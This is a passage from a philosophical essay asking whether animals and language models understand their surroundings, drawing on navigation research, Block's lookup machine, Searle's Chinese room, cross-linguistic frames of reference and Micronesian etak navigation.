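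This definition is so thin that it may include too much. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, so part of the thermostat tracks the temperature through a stable link. Freeborn can answer that systematic understanding comes in degrees, which he illustrates with planetary orbits. Tycho Brahe had accurate records and could predict a planet's position by filling in the gaps between them. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. Gauss went further by relating the form of that law to a field spreading out evenly in three dimensions. A thermostat would rank so far below Brahe that it hardly matters whether we call what it has understanding.

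The robin has a low degree of systematic understanding. Its compass uses one compact rule that works over a whole hemisphere but predicts only direction. The bat's rule, that a buzz means there is food where it came from, also tracks a real regularity, which holds only while other bats are around. Freeborn doesn't give a verdict on language models. He thinks researchers must first ask whether a model understands human language, and then, separately, whether this gives it any understanding of the world. A model that gives good directions may understand only the language, if it has learned how people describe walks through the city but not how the streets fit together.

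### Understanding more than the parts

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the term "world model", one for a model that helps a system interpret its present situation and one for a model that generates possible futures. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a model that did both might still fall short of human-level understanding.

Their main example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is an imaginary computer built from dominoes that spring back up after falling, laid out so that the falling patterns test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips over the first. The dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall if the machine finds a divisor, and those in a "prime stretch" fall if it finds none. Since 641 is prime, the divisor stretch stays standing. If asked why a domino there never fell,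 a system that tracked every domino could answer that its neighbours never fell either, and could trace this back to the beginning. But it would miss the explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. In 1990, the mathematician Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily check each step but struggle to see why the proof works. In physics, Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain fixed orbits. A student could picture electrons jumping between these orbits without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at specific frequencies. Karl Popper held that such a student hasn't understood the theory as a solution to a problem.

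A defender of world models can reply that the model should include abstract facts too, with "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that the theory would then be impossible to refute, because a defender could repair any failure by adding another state. This is a fair complaint about world models as a general theory of understanding, but researchers could still test whether a particular system has such a state. For example, they could add one more domino to the input. A system that represents only dominoes must follow the whole cascade to find out what happens, while one that also represents what the machine is for can predict at once that the divisor stretch will fall, because 642 is even. The second system could also make the corresponding prediction about an electronic machine that tests for primes.

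Gupta and Pruthi claim only that understanding doesn't consist in having a world model, not that AI systems can't understand. Their examples concern explanations and theories, so they apply more to understanding navigation as a subject than to knowing one's way. A robin can find its winter quarters without any idea why magnetic field lines dip. This difference could matter more for the language model. The streets of an old town may curve because they follow a wall demolished centuries ago. An accurate inner street map would include the curves but not the reason for them.

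### The right history

In the northern hemisphere, bacteria that steer by chains of magnetite swim downwards, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. It isn't obvious whether the chain represents magnetic north or water with little oxygen, and examining the crystals wouldn't settle it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that the chain represents water with little oxygen, because the bacteria have chains today as a result of the chains leading their ancestors to such water. On her account, if someone uses a magnet to lead a bacterium up to the surface, the bacterium has misrepresented where the safe water is.

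Chen and colleagues treat theories like this as a possible addition to either main account. The addition would require that the system's model or ability also came about through the right kind of connection with the target. The robin easily meets this requirement, since its compass evolved because it got the robin's ancestors to suitable places. The bat that follows buzzes meets it too, if it is drawn to them because they led it or its ancestors to insects.

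The language model also has a history of correction, but its training rewarded it for predicting text. Some philosophers argue that this is enough to connect it with the city. A person today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him, and a model that learns from their texts could join that chain. Critics reply that the connection requires sensory contact with the world, or an intention to communicate that models lack.

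In 1987, Donald Davidson devised the best-known problem for historical requirements, a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and greets his friends. Davidson concluded that this "Swampman" would have no thoughts, because it had never encountered anything it could think about. Many people find this hard to accept, and it seems no easier to accept about a robin assembled by lightning, which would fly in the same direction as an ordinary robin and arrive on the same day.

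Millikan replies that her theory describes what representations actually are, so an imaginary accident doesn't refute it. A weaker requirement is that history determines what a system understands, but not whether it understands anything. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned a great deal about a patient called Alex. It would be in the same internal state if it had treated a different but very similar Alex. Arguably, it understands only the Alex it has met. The weaker requirement seems more plausible because it explains why contact matters without denying that the swamp robin could find its way. Neither version requires a system to resemble people, since a bacterium can have the right history.

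### Conscious experience

A person who has never been able to see colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red. In a 2017 article, the philosopher David Bourget argued that such a person doesn't fully grasp what he believes because he lacks conscious experience of colour, even though he can draw the right inferences. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a person can read and believe that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn seems to add something.

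One objection to Bourget's argument is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. But Bourget's argument concerns the experience of the thing understood, such as a colour, not the feeling of having understood it. A more serious objection is that experience might cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate inner model of love without having been in love, but Chen and colleagues point out that the model, once formed, could itself constitute the understanding.

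The requirement is most plausible for understanding experiences, like grief or the taste of strawberries, and less plausible for understanding the layout of a city. People often drive a familiar route while thinking about something else, and we don't usually conclude that they have stopped knowing where they are going. Nobody knows what it is like for a robin to detect a magnetic field, or whether it is like anything. Defenders of the requirement can accept nonhuman kinds of experience, but they have no agreed way to find out whether a bird or a machine has any.

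| Account or requirement | Robin on its first migration | Bat that only follows | Language model giving directions | Human likeness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner model of how things depend on one another | Very little understanding, because it represents a direction but no places | None of where insects are | Yes, if an inner layout of the streets produces its directions | Little |
| Ability to go on correctly | Yes on the normal route, no if displaced | Only while other bats are hunting | Yes, if its directions work in new cases | Little |
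| Ability to explain why | No | No | Possibly | A great deal, because it requires language |
| Systematic understanding | A low degree | A low degree, limited to what the calls indicate | Open, and possibly limited to language | Very little |
| Added requirement: the right history | Meets it | Meets it | Disputed | None |
| Added requirement: conscious experience | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, and many philosophers doubt it | Consciousness, though not necessarily of a human kind |

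### Competence without comprehension

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will then get all the food its foster parents bring, though it has presumably never thought about this. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explain why natural selection favoured the behaviour, although neither the animal nor anything else ever had them in mind. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he called the general pattern "competence without comprehension" and compared it to a computer, which can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

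The robin fits this description in one respect. It has a good reason to leave northern Europe in autumn, since insects will soon be scarce. But a caged robin becomes restless at the usual time even though it has food, so it probably isn't responding to an expected shortage. The bird doesn't seem to grasp the reason for its journey, but it may still understand the route. These are different things to understand, just as a commuter can know her way to work without knowing why the company chose that site.

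Dennett thought that comprehension consisted of competences and came in degrees, rather than being a special ingredient that an animal either had or lacked. He had earlier distinguished four kinds of creature. "Darwinian" creatures behave in ways that evolution has fixed. "Skinnerian" creatures try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward. "Popperian" creatures can first try out actions in an inner model, so that, as Popper put it, their hypotheses die instead of them. "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools from others, such as words and maps.

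A robin flying on an inherited heading is mostly Darwinian, and it becomes partly Skinnerian if it learns which stopping places have food. A reed warbler that chooses a new heading in its cage might be Popperian, unless it is following a simple rule. The language model fits the scheme badly. It is full of the words and descriptions that Gregorian creatures use, but it didn't acquire them by first learning to get around in the world.

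A critic may reply that adding up competences never amounts to comprehension, because comprehension means grasping a reason as a reason, which only a creature that can ask why and recognise a bad answer can do. This is plausible for understanding reasons, but much less so for understanding routes. People often understand more than they can put into words. Freeborn mentions a physicist who catches a ball without using equations, adjusting to its flight in a fraction of a second. If her competence shows some tacit understanding of how balls move, it is hard to see why a bat chasing a moth couldn't have tacit understanding too.

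### Knowledge without much understanding

Knowledge seems to require less than understanding does. L. A. Paul's 2026 taxonomy of knowledge extends from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 nerve cells, to language models. In a 2024 article, Paul and Yildirim granted that language models gain "instrumental knowledge" by generating the next word, and asked how much of it amounts to the "worldly knowledge" that people have through structured models of the world.

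Knowledge may require less than understanding, partly because a single fact can be enough. Someone who learns from a timetable that the last ferry leaves at six knows when it leaves, but needn't understand anything about ferries. Another reason is that some philosophers require little more for knowledge than a reliable way of getting things right. Ernest Sosa calls this "animal knowledge", in people as well as animals, and distinguishes it from "reflective knowledge", which includes some view of why one's way of getting things right is reliable. A robin's compass could give it animal knowledge of which way to fly, if a robin can have anything like a belief.

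This raises a doubt about the argument from animal navigation, which infers that the robin understands something about how to get to its goal because it knows its way there. If the robin knows only that its goal lies in a certain direction, the inference is doubtful. But knowing one's way usually involves knowing more than one fact. A fruit bat that can reach the same tree from many starting points must be sensitive to how its position affects the direction of the tree, which is close to what Grimm means by grasping a dependence. The argument needs only one good case, and the inference is much safer for the bat than for a young robin.

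Understanding doesn't always require more than knowledge does. Suppose someone takes a history of the Comanche from a shelf, and it happens to be the only accurate one there. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know the facts she read, because she picked the accurate book by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig used an example of this kind to argue that she can still understand the history, because she grasps how the events fit together. Others think that luck can prevent understanding too. If Kvanvig is right, a language model that learned a city's layout from text of very mixed quality might have a stronger claim to understanding the layout than to knowing any particular fact about it.

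### Contact with the world and something at stake

Even if some animals understand their surroundings by different means than we do, language models may differ from those animals in ways that matter. The magnetic field that guides the robin acts on its body as it flies, and the bird may die if it goes the wrong way. The language model learned about the city from what people wrote, and nothing happens to it if it sends the tourist to the wrong place.

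Contact with the world lets a system detect its mistakes. If the council closes a bridge after the model's training ends, the model may go on sending people across it. A live map would solve this problem, and Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from an "embedded" one that can consult such outside resources as it works. The two could deserve different verdicts on whether they understand. Text also varies in how closely it is connected with its subject. Training a model on text produced by other models weakens its connection with the world, and doing so repeatedly can cause "model collapse", a lasting decline in performance.

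But people learn about most places from records too. Immanuel Kant, who spent his life in and around Königsberg and never saw Westminster Bridge, is said to have described it so exactly that an English visitor asked how many years he had lived in London. Critics of language models can reply that Kant had crossed other bridges, so he could draw on his experience of width, stone and water. This reply is reasonable, but it requires only that a system has had contact with something relevant, not with everything it understands. The reply would also be weaker against a model that had learned from images and from moving a robot than against one that had learned only from text.

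The model's dependence on records also weakens the comparison with the robin. People had found their way around the city and written down what they knew before the model learned it. In this respect the model is more like the bat that follows other bats. Unlike that bat, it no longer needs the others once it has learned from them, so it may be closer to a tourist who has memorised a guide's directions. It would be doing more than repeating directions if it could give a correct route between two places that no text had connected.

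According to the argument from stakes, a system must care about something in order to understand. The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". If nothing matters to a system, one might argue, then nothing can be a mistake for it. A robin that heads out to sea puts its own survival at risk, but when a computer gives a tourist wrong directions, they are a mistake only from the tourist's point of view.

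This explains why animals tend to have fairly accurate representations, but it is less clear that understanding itself requires a stake. A bored pupil who doesn't mind failing can still understand Pythagoras's theorem. One could reply that she cares about other things, and that a creature that cared about nothing couldn't understand anything. But then understanding no longer requires a stake in the target, and a supporter would have to explain how caring about unrelated things helps her understand the theorem. The argument is stronger for targets like danger or hunger, which are hard to describe without mentioning what matters to the creature.

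## Can right answers come from the wrong kind of process?

If understanding is simply an ability, anything that gives the right answers across a domain understands that domain, however it gets them. The best-known objection uses the example of an imaginary machine that looks up every answer in a list.

### A conversation from a list

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a person exchanging typed messages with it could tell it from a human. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), pointed out that such a judge might be too easily fooled, or too quick to reject a machine with an odd style. He therefore considered a better definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He then described a machine that would meet this definition:

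1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the second party's replies are sensible. They might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge responds. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
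4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine always replies sensibly, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He inferred that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each word of a 20-word reply, so the number of possible replies is

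10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

The number of these strings is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, but most of them are gibberish, so Block used a smaller figure. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a number he admitted choosing at random. Even so, an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Then only the judge's 50 sentences would vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

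Block said his argument did not require the machine to be physically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity must be intelligent, even if the laws of physics prevent anyone from building it. He added that the machine might be physically possible, for instance if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information.

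A smaller machine of the same kind would be easy to build. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a phone could store a good move for each one where the game isn't over. The phone would never lose, but few people would say it understood the game. However, someone who thinks understanding is an ability can explain why it doesn't without looking inside the phone. If the players agree that three in a row now loses, the stored moves become useless, while a child who understands the game can adapt. Any list we could build will leave out something that a person with understanding can do.

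Block's machine is also limited, because it runs out of replies after an hour. Block answered that people eventually stop too, if only because they die, and that the programmers could make a longer list for a longer test. A critic could reply that a person with unlimited time and memory could go on, while the machine could not. Block conceded this, but pointed out that the critic has to talk about inner mechanisms to say which parts of a person would need more memory, and so has accepted that the process matters. Daniel Dennett wanted to add that an intelligent system must not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block gave a similar answer, that this is also a condition on the inner process.

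Block seems to be right that understanding does not consist in giving right answers, but his opponents can still treat right answers as good evidence of it. No real machine could store a list as large as his, so a real system that replies sensibly to a very wide range of remarks must be doing something other than looking up replies in such a list. The evidence is weaker when the questions are few or predictable, because a short list might cover them.

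It is harder to say what is wrong with the machine. Block compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant only because of the grandmasters. This suggests that the machine fails because its replies are really the programmers'. But Block added in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. In his view, it lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admitted he couldn't say much more than that.

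### The program with the lower score

Chen and colleagues' two imaginary programs suggest what might be missing. LOOK-UP, which has only a list of measured distances, scored 83% on a test about falling objects, while EQUATION, which uses a formula, scored 76%. LOOK-UP scored higher because its measurements include the effect of air resistance.

LOOK-UP scores higher only if nearly all the questions are about times on the list. Suppose it gets every question about an unlisted time wrong, while EQUATION is right 76% of the time on any question. LOOK-UP's overall score is then 83% multiplied by the share of questions about listed times, which falls below 76% once more than about 8% of the questions are about unlisted times. If half are, LOOK-UP scores 41.5% and EQUATION still scores 76%.

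Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about the original result. Dr Benchmark, who thinks the test score is at least part of what understanding is, says LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account that counts performance on new cases can also favour EQUATION. The verdict is less clear on theories that require the right history. LOOK-UP's entries come directly from real falling objects, so it might have some understanding of something narrow, such as how those objects fell in that air, but it would be too generous to say it understands gravity.

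A small change to LOOK-UP makes the contrast less sharp. Suppose it estimates a missing distance by drawing a straight line between the nearest two entries. Using the formula's figures for simplicity, an object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds and 44.1 metres in 3 seconds, so LOOK-UP would estimate 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, close to the formula's 30.6. But if the list ends at 3 seconds and LOOK-UP extends the same line to 10 seconds, it gets about 216 metres instead of 490. The new program is partly a list and partly a procedure, and it generalises over a short range.

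People also combine memory and reasoning. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, note that people often rely on memory for tasks that seem to require reasoning. They object that critics who dismiss language models as mere memorisers often give no evidence of how much the models rely on memory. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, and this doesn't count against their understanding of multiplication. They can also work out 37 × 48, which they have probably never memorised.

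### Octopuses and corkscrews

None of this shows that the process has to be human. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument against this requirement in a 1967 paper, later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He was attacking the theory that mental states such as pain are particular states of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours can't share our sensations or beliefs, however similar their behaviour and inner organisation. *Putnam on identity theory*, a course handout from the University of Notre Dame, quotes his main counterexample. If a mammal and an octopus share even one psychological state, but the state has a different physical basis in each, then psychological states can't all be brain states. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation.

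In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that such comparisons apply different standards to minds and brains. The description of minds is loose, so a hungry octopus and a hungry person count as being in the same state, but the description of brains is detailed, so their brains count as different. If we described hunger in as much detail, octopus hunger might turn out to be a different psychological state from human hunger, with different causes and effects. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have added that not every physical difference is relevant. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one may remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't show that there are two ways to remove a cork.

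In navigation, the objection is that a robin and a hiker both "know the way" only because the phrase is so loose. Their internal states surely differ when described in enough detail, but so do those of two hikers if one remembers a series of turns and the other pictures the hills. To exclude the robin, a critic would have to find a level of detail at which people are alike and the robin differs, and then explain why that level matters for understanding.

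Putnam's argument is also limited because it mainly concerns what Marr called the implementational level, the physical material that carries out a process. Someone could accept that silicon can do whatever nerve cells do and still hold that understanding requires the same steps a human takes.

### Too strict or too generous

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) criticizes functionalism, which many philosophers adopted in place of the theory Putnam attacked. Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, including other mental states. Block called a theory "chauvinist" if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and "liberal" if it attributes them to systems that don't. He doubted that any version could avoid both faults.

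Block imagines Martians who enjoy our films and read our scientific journals. Psychologists discover that Martian minds store information where ours calculate, or use many axioms and few rules of inference where ours do the reverse. If we defined mental states by the detailed findings of human psychology, we would have to conclude that the Martians have no beliefs or desires, a conclusion Block calls "crude human chauvinism".

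Suppose instead that we define mental states by what common sense says about them. That definition would cover a robot with little men in its head. Each man watches for one combination of a light and a symbol on a notice board, and when it appears, he presses a button and changes the symbol. Together they make the robot behave exactly like a particular person, but Block doubted that the robot would have any experiences.

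Block found the same problem with a system's inputs and outputs. If a definition of the mind mentions arms and legs, it excludes intelligent snakes and creatures that communicate by magnetic fields. If it allows any inputs and outputs, a rich enough sheikh could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits followed the same pattern as his own mental states. He thought it obvious that the economy would still not have a mind.

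A theory of what it takes to understand a route faces the same two dangers. It excludes robins and blind people if it requires seeing landmarks, and it includes rivers, which reliably reach the sea, if it requires only that something end up in the right place. But the problem seems easier here than it was for functionalism. Functionalists wanted to define the mind without mental terms, and many insisted on describing its inputs and outputs physically. A theory of understanding can instead describe an input by the information it carries about the system's position, whether it arrives through the eyes or a magnetic sense. This excludes rivers, because they don't use information about where the sea is. The drawback is that the theory needs an account of representation, which philosophers also dispute.

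Block regarded his argument as a challenge, not a proof. He allowed that scientists might one day develop a "universal psychology" that covered humans, Martians and everything else with a mind.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. In Searle's view, the man does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand the Chinese.

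Chen and colleagues liken the man in Searle's Chinese room to LOOK-UP, but Searle's conclusion also applies to EQUATION. The rulebook could contain a general procedure that works for questions nobody has asked before, and the man would still not understand Chinese.

Searle argued that the room lacks the brain's causal powers. In his view, the brain produces understanding through its biology, and a program that simulates the brain doesn't reproduce those powers, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have the same powers, and compared the question with whether photosynthesis requires chlorophyll. A robin has a brain, so it may have the relevant powers even if it navigates quite differently from a person. The view's weakness is that Searle didn't identify these powers, so it is hard to see how anybody could check whether a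 machine has them.

The most common response, the "systems reply", is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the larger system made up of him, the rulebook and his notes does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if a system inside the man understood Chinese, then so would the man. Defenders of the systems reply deny this. If someone asked him in English about his favourite food, he might say roast beef. If someone asked in Chinese, the memorised rules might lead him to write "dumplings" without knowing what it meant. It would be natural to attribute these answers to two different systems in one head. This shows that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the second system, but it gives no reason to think that system understands anything.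 Searle also complained that the reply was too generous, a fault Block calls liberalism, since stomachs and thermostats could count as processing information too.

Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese room is persuasive largely because we picture a man consulting a fixed rulebook. In such a book, the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no relation to each other beyond what the rules state. Modern neural networks instead learn from data, and their representations of words and things have a structure of similarities and distances that nobody wrote down.

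Searle could replace the rulebook with the numbers that make up a language model. A fairly small model, with 7 billion numbers, needs about 14 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or part of a word, which would take a man about 440 years at one per second without sleep. We could then infer very little about the whole calculation from his ignorance of Chinese. Still, the argument doesn't depend on speed or on a fixed rulebook, and Kim accepts that its formal structure may survive. Its conclusion now seems less obvious, though.

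### Testing a general and flexible procedure

Searle's objection concerns a system's physical powers. A critic may instead object that a system doesn't follow the same steps as a person. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up with the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". They consider the reply that human thought is the natural standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from what humans write. They agree that researchers have to start by looking for something like human abilities, but in their view the human case doesn't set conditions that every other system has to meet.

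Hussain and colleagues make a similar complaint about dismissing a language model as "just a machine". If thinking is human by definition, machines can't think, but that definition isn't much use to science. Biologists found it useful to stop reserving emotion and self-awareness for people. They also parody the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor", where a token is a word or part of a word. By the same reasoning, evolution made humans "just next-child producers". Both descriptions overlook that a simple goal can produce a complicated system.

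Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are, and this test works well for a table of sums. A table that covers every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but it can't add 1 to 1,000.

Block's list is a harder case because it already contains every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, so within that hour there are no new cases for it to get wrong. The proposal excludes the list only if "general" describes the procedure and not just the range of right answers. On that reading, the list fails because nothing the machine does in one conversation helps it with another. On Block's figures, the machine would need 10¹⁵ times as many stored conversations for each further sentence from the judge, while a person can answer one more question without any such addition.

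A desert ant does much better. Suppose an ant walks 50 short stretches, each in one of eight directions. There are 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, such walks, and no ant could store a way home for each of them. But path integration needs only two numbers, the ant's distance east and its distance north of the nest, and it works even for walks that no ant has ever taken. The method is general but not very flexible, because an ant that a researcher has carried to its own nest entrance still runs away from it. On this criterion, an ant is competent at getting home only from places it has walked to.

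A young robin seems to have a general way of finding directions, but not of finding its winter quarters. Its magnetic compass follows a rule that doesn't depend on familiar places, as the Wiltschkos' robins showed when they mistakenly turned round in an artificial field. But a young robin on its first journey would probably miss its winter quarters if it were moved far off course, as the young starlings did.

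Whether a system can generalise doesn't settle every case. Block also imagined a computer that predicts what a particular person would do by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. It would generalise as well as she does, because it would respond to every new situation exactly as she would. Block thought it was arguably not intelligent, although he admitted that he hadn't fully made the case. Searle would certainly say that it understood nothing, but both would need a reason other than a failure to generalise.

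A process that fails to generalise does so whether or not it resembles ours. A hiker told only to walk south-west for ten days will miss his destination if a helicopter drops him in the wrong valley, for the same reason as a displaced young starling. Block's example is a person who speaks only English but has memorised a set of replies in Chinese. He doesn't understand Chinese, even though he is human, while the Martians understand our films even though they process information differently. According to Block, psychologism rules out certain kinds of process as sources of intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't require all intelligent behaviour to come from the same kind. A critic who says that a robin or a language model doesn't understand something therefore needs to show where its process breaks down or what else it lacks, not just that people do it differently.

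## Do people all divide up the world in the same way?

People who clearly know their surroundings remember them in different coordinates, and some get around without anything much like a map. A critic who complains that a bird or a machine doesn't do a task "the way people do it" assumes that people have one way of doing it, which is false for navigation at least.

### Left of the spoon or north of it

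An English speaker might ask for the fork to the left of the spoon, while a speaker of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian Aboriginal language, would ask for the fork to the north of it, and might tell a friend that there is an ant on his south leg. *Can language restructure cognition?*, by Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, distinguishes three "frames of reference", or coordinate systems for saying where one thing is in relation to another. A relative frame uses the viewer's body, as in "the ball is to the left of the chair". An intrinsic frame uses the parts of the other object, as in "the ball is at the chair's front". An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, as in "the ball is north of the chair". Only the relative description becomes false if the viewer walks round to the far side, and only the intrinsic one does if somebody turns the chair round.

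Many languages make little or no use of the relative frame. Speakers who depend on the absolute frame need what Majid and colleagues call a "mental compass", which tracks their bearings constantly, even indoors. They also have to remember the bearings of each scene, because they can't work them out later from a memory of left and right alone. Most English speakers would find it hard to say whether the door of their childhood bedroom was in the north wall. *Returning the tables* (Levinson, Kita and colleagues, 2002) mentions two films of the same story, told two years apart in an Aboriginal community. Every direction matched across the two tellings, including the westward roll of a capsizing boat.

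Brown and Levinson (1993), in *Linguistic and nonlinguistic coding of spatial arrays*, tested whether people also use these frames when they aren't speaking. They compared Dutch speakers with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico whose word for "uphill" also means roughly "south", even on flat ground. The best-known task goes like this:

1. The researcher puts three toy animals in a row on a table, all facing north, say, which is to the participant's right.
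2. The researcher removes the animals. After a delay, the participant turns through 180° to face a second table.
3. The researcher hands the animals back and asks the participant to make the same row again.

Someone using a relative frame will make the animals face right, which is now south, while someone using an absolute frame will make them face north, which is now left. Both answers are correct. The Dutch overwhelmingly gave the relative answer, and the Tzeltal speakers mostly gave the absolute one. In a similar task with dots on cards, over 80% of Tzeltal speakers gave the absolute answer on at least six of eight trials, so Majid and colleagues class them as "absolute thinkers".

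Even when people give the same response, they can compute it differently. Japanese speakers, who mostly use the relative frame, sometimes point in the true direction of a place when giving directions. Speakers of absolute languages do this without hesitating, but Japanese speakers often glance along the visible part of the route and turn their shoulders first, apparently working out the direction from remembered turns.

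Researchers dispute whether language causes these differences. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, noted that the Dutch had done the animal task in a laboratory, while the Tzeltal speakers had done it outdoors, on their hill, near a large house. They gave the task to English-speaking students in Philadelphia. In a room with the blinds down, nearly all gave relative answers. With the blinds up and the university library in view, or outdoors, about half gave absolute ones. They then put a pair of toy ducks at one end of each table. Students mostly gave relative answers if the ducks were always on their right, and absolute answers if the ducks were always at the south end.

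Levinson and colleagues replied that speakers of Arrernte, another Australian language, had given absolute answers in a windowless room. They also tested 20 Dutch students outdoors, among conspicuous buildings, who gave an average of 0.60 absolute answers out of five, against 0.55 for Dutch people indoors. As for the ducks, a student could simply remember that the animals were facing them. English speakers routinely use intrinsic descriptions like this, and in this set-up it produces the same row as an absolute one. The reply seems convincing about the ducks but accounts less well for the students who changed their answers outdoors, though Levinson and colleagues suspect that the easier version of the task left these students free to guess what the experimenter wanted.

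Later evidence makes it harder to assign each language community a single frame of reference. Pitt, Carstensen and colleagues (2022), in *Different reference frames on different axes*, tested 30 adults from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon. The participants touched one of five cups in a row, turned round, and touched the "same" cup in another row. When the cups ran from left to right, 71% of the answers preserved the cup's position relative to the surroundings. When they ran from front to back, 76% preserved its position relative to the body. Nearly all the participants could name their left and right hands, so a lack of words for them doesn't explain the result. Pitt and colleagues suggest that people use whichever frame has directions that are easier to tell apart. Left and right are easy to confuse, which is why children learning to read often mix up "b"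 and "d".

The animal task measures only what people choose to do, not what they can do. Haun (2011) reports that Dutch and Namibian schoolchildren did worse when told to use the frame that their community doesn't favour, which suggests a difference in ability too. But when Tzeltal speakers were given puzzles with only one right answer, they easily solved those that favoured a body-centred solution. Bohnemeyer and Levinson answer that language affects thinking much as any other expertise does, which would make the unfamiliar frame harder to use but not impossible.

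Whatever causes these differences, people don't have a single format that a robin or a machine could fail to match. In Levinson's view, communities differ in how they habitually represent a table top, while in Li and Gleitman's, one student can represent it in either way, depending on what is outside the window.

### The islands that move

The Micronesian navigators who treat the canoe as still and the islands as moving use a method called *etak*. The American anthropologist Thomas Gladwin described it in *East Is a Big Bird* (1970), after learning from a navigator named Hipour on Puluwat, an atoll with about 400 inhabitants. These voyages were routine, and Gladwin's book describes 73 trips between islands in 16 months, according to *Navigation and Logic on Puluwat Atoll* (Knight, 2020).

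The method works as follows:

1. The navigator divides the horizon by the points where particular stars rise and set, and he has memorised which point each island lies under, as seen from other islands. He steers for the point above his destination. When he can't see the stars, he can steer by the ocean swells, of which navigators recognise up to eight, according to the Penn Museum.
2. He chooses a reference island off to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. He knows which star point it lies under from the island he is leaving, and which it will lie under from his destination.
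3. Once out of sight of land, he imagines that the canoe has stopped. The destination comes towards him, the home island falls behind, and the reference island slides backwards along the horizon.
4. Each time the reference island passes from one star point to the next, the canoe has completed one segment, or *etak*. When the island reaches its last star point, he should be close to land.

Suppose the destination is 100 miles due north and the reference island is 50 miles west of the halfway point. The island lies to the north-west at the start, due west at the halfway point, and to the south-west at the end. If 32 star points were evenly spaced around the horizon, the island would pass through eight segments, ranging from about 17 miles of sailing for the first to about 10 for the fourth.

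The navigator can't see the reference island, so he judges how far it has "moved" from the canoe's speed and the time that has passed. *Etak* is therefore a way of keeping a dead-reckoning estimate in mind. On a chart, each island has a fixed position r and the ship's position c changes, so a navigator must calculate r − c to find where an island is relative to the ship. In *etak*, the navigator pictures r − c directly. A desert ant's home vector is the same kind of quantity, since it gives the position of the nest relative to the ant. In this one respect, the ant's method is closer to Hipour's than to that of a ship's officer with a chart.

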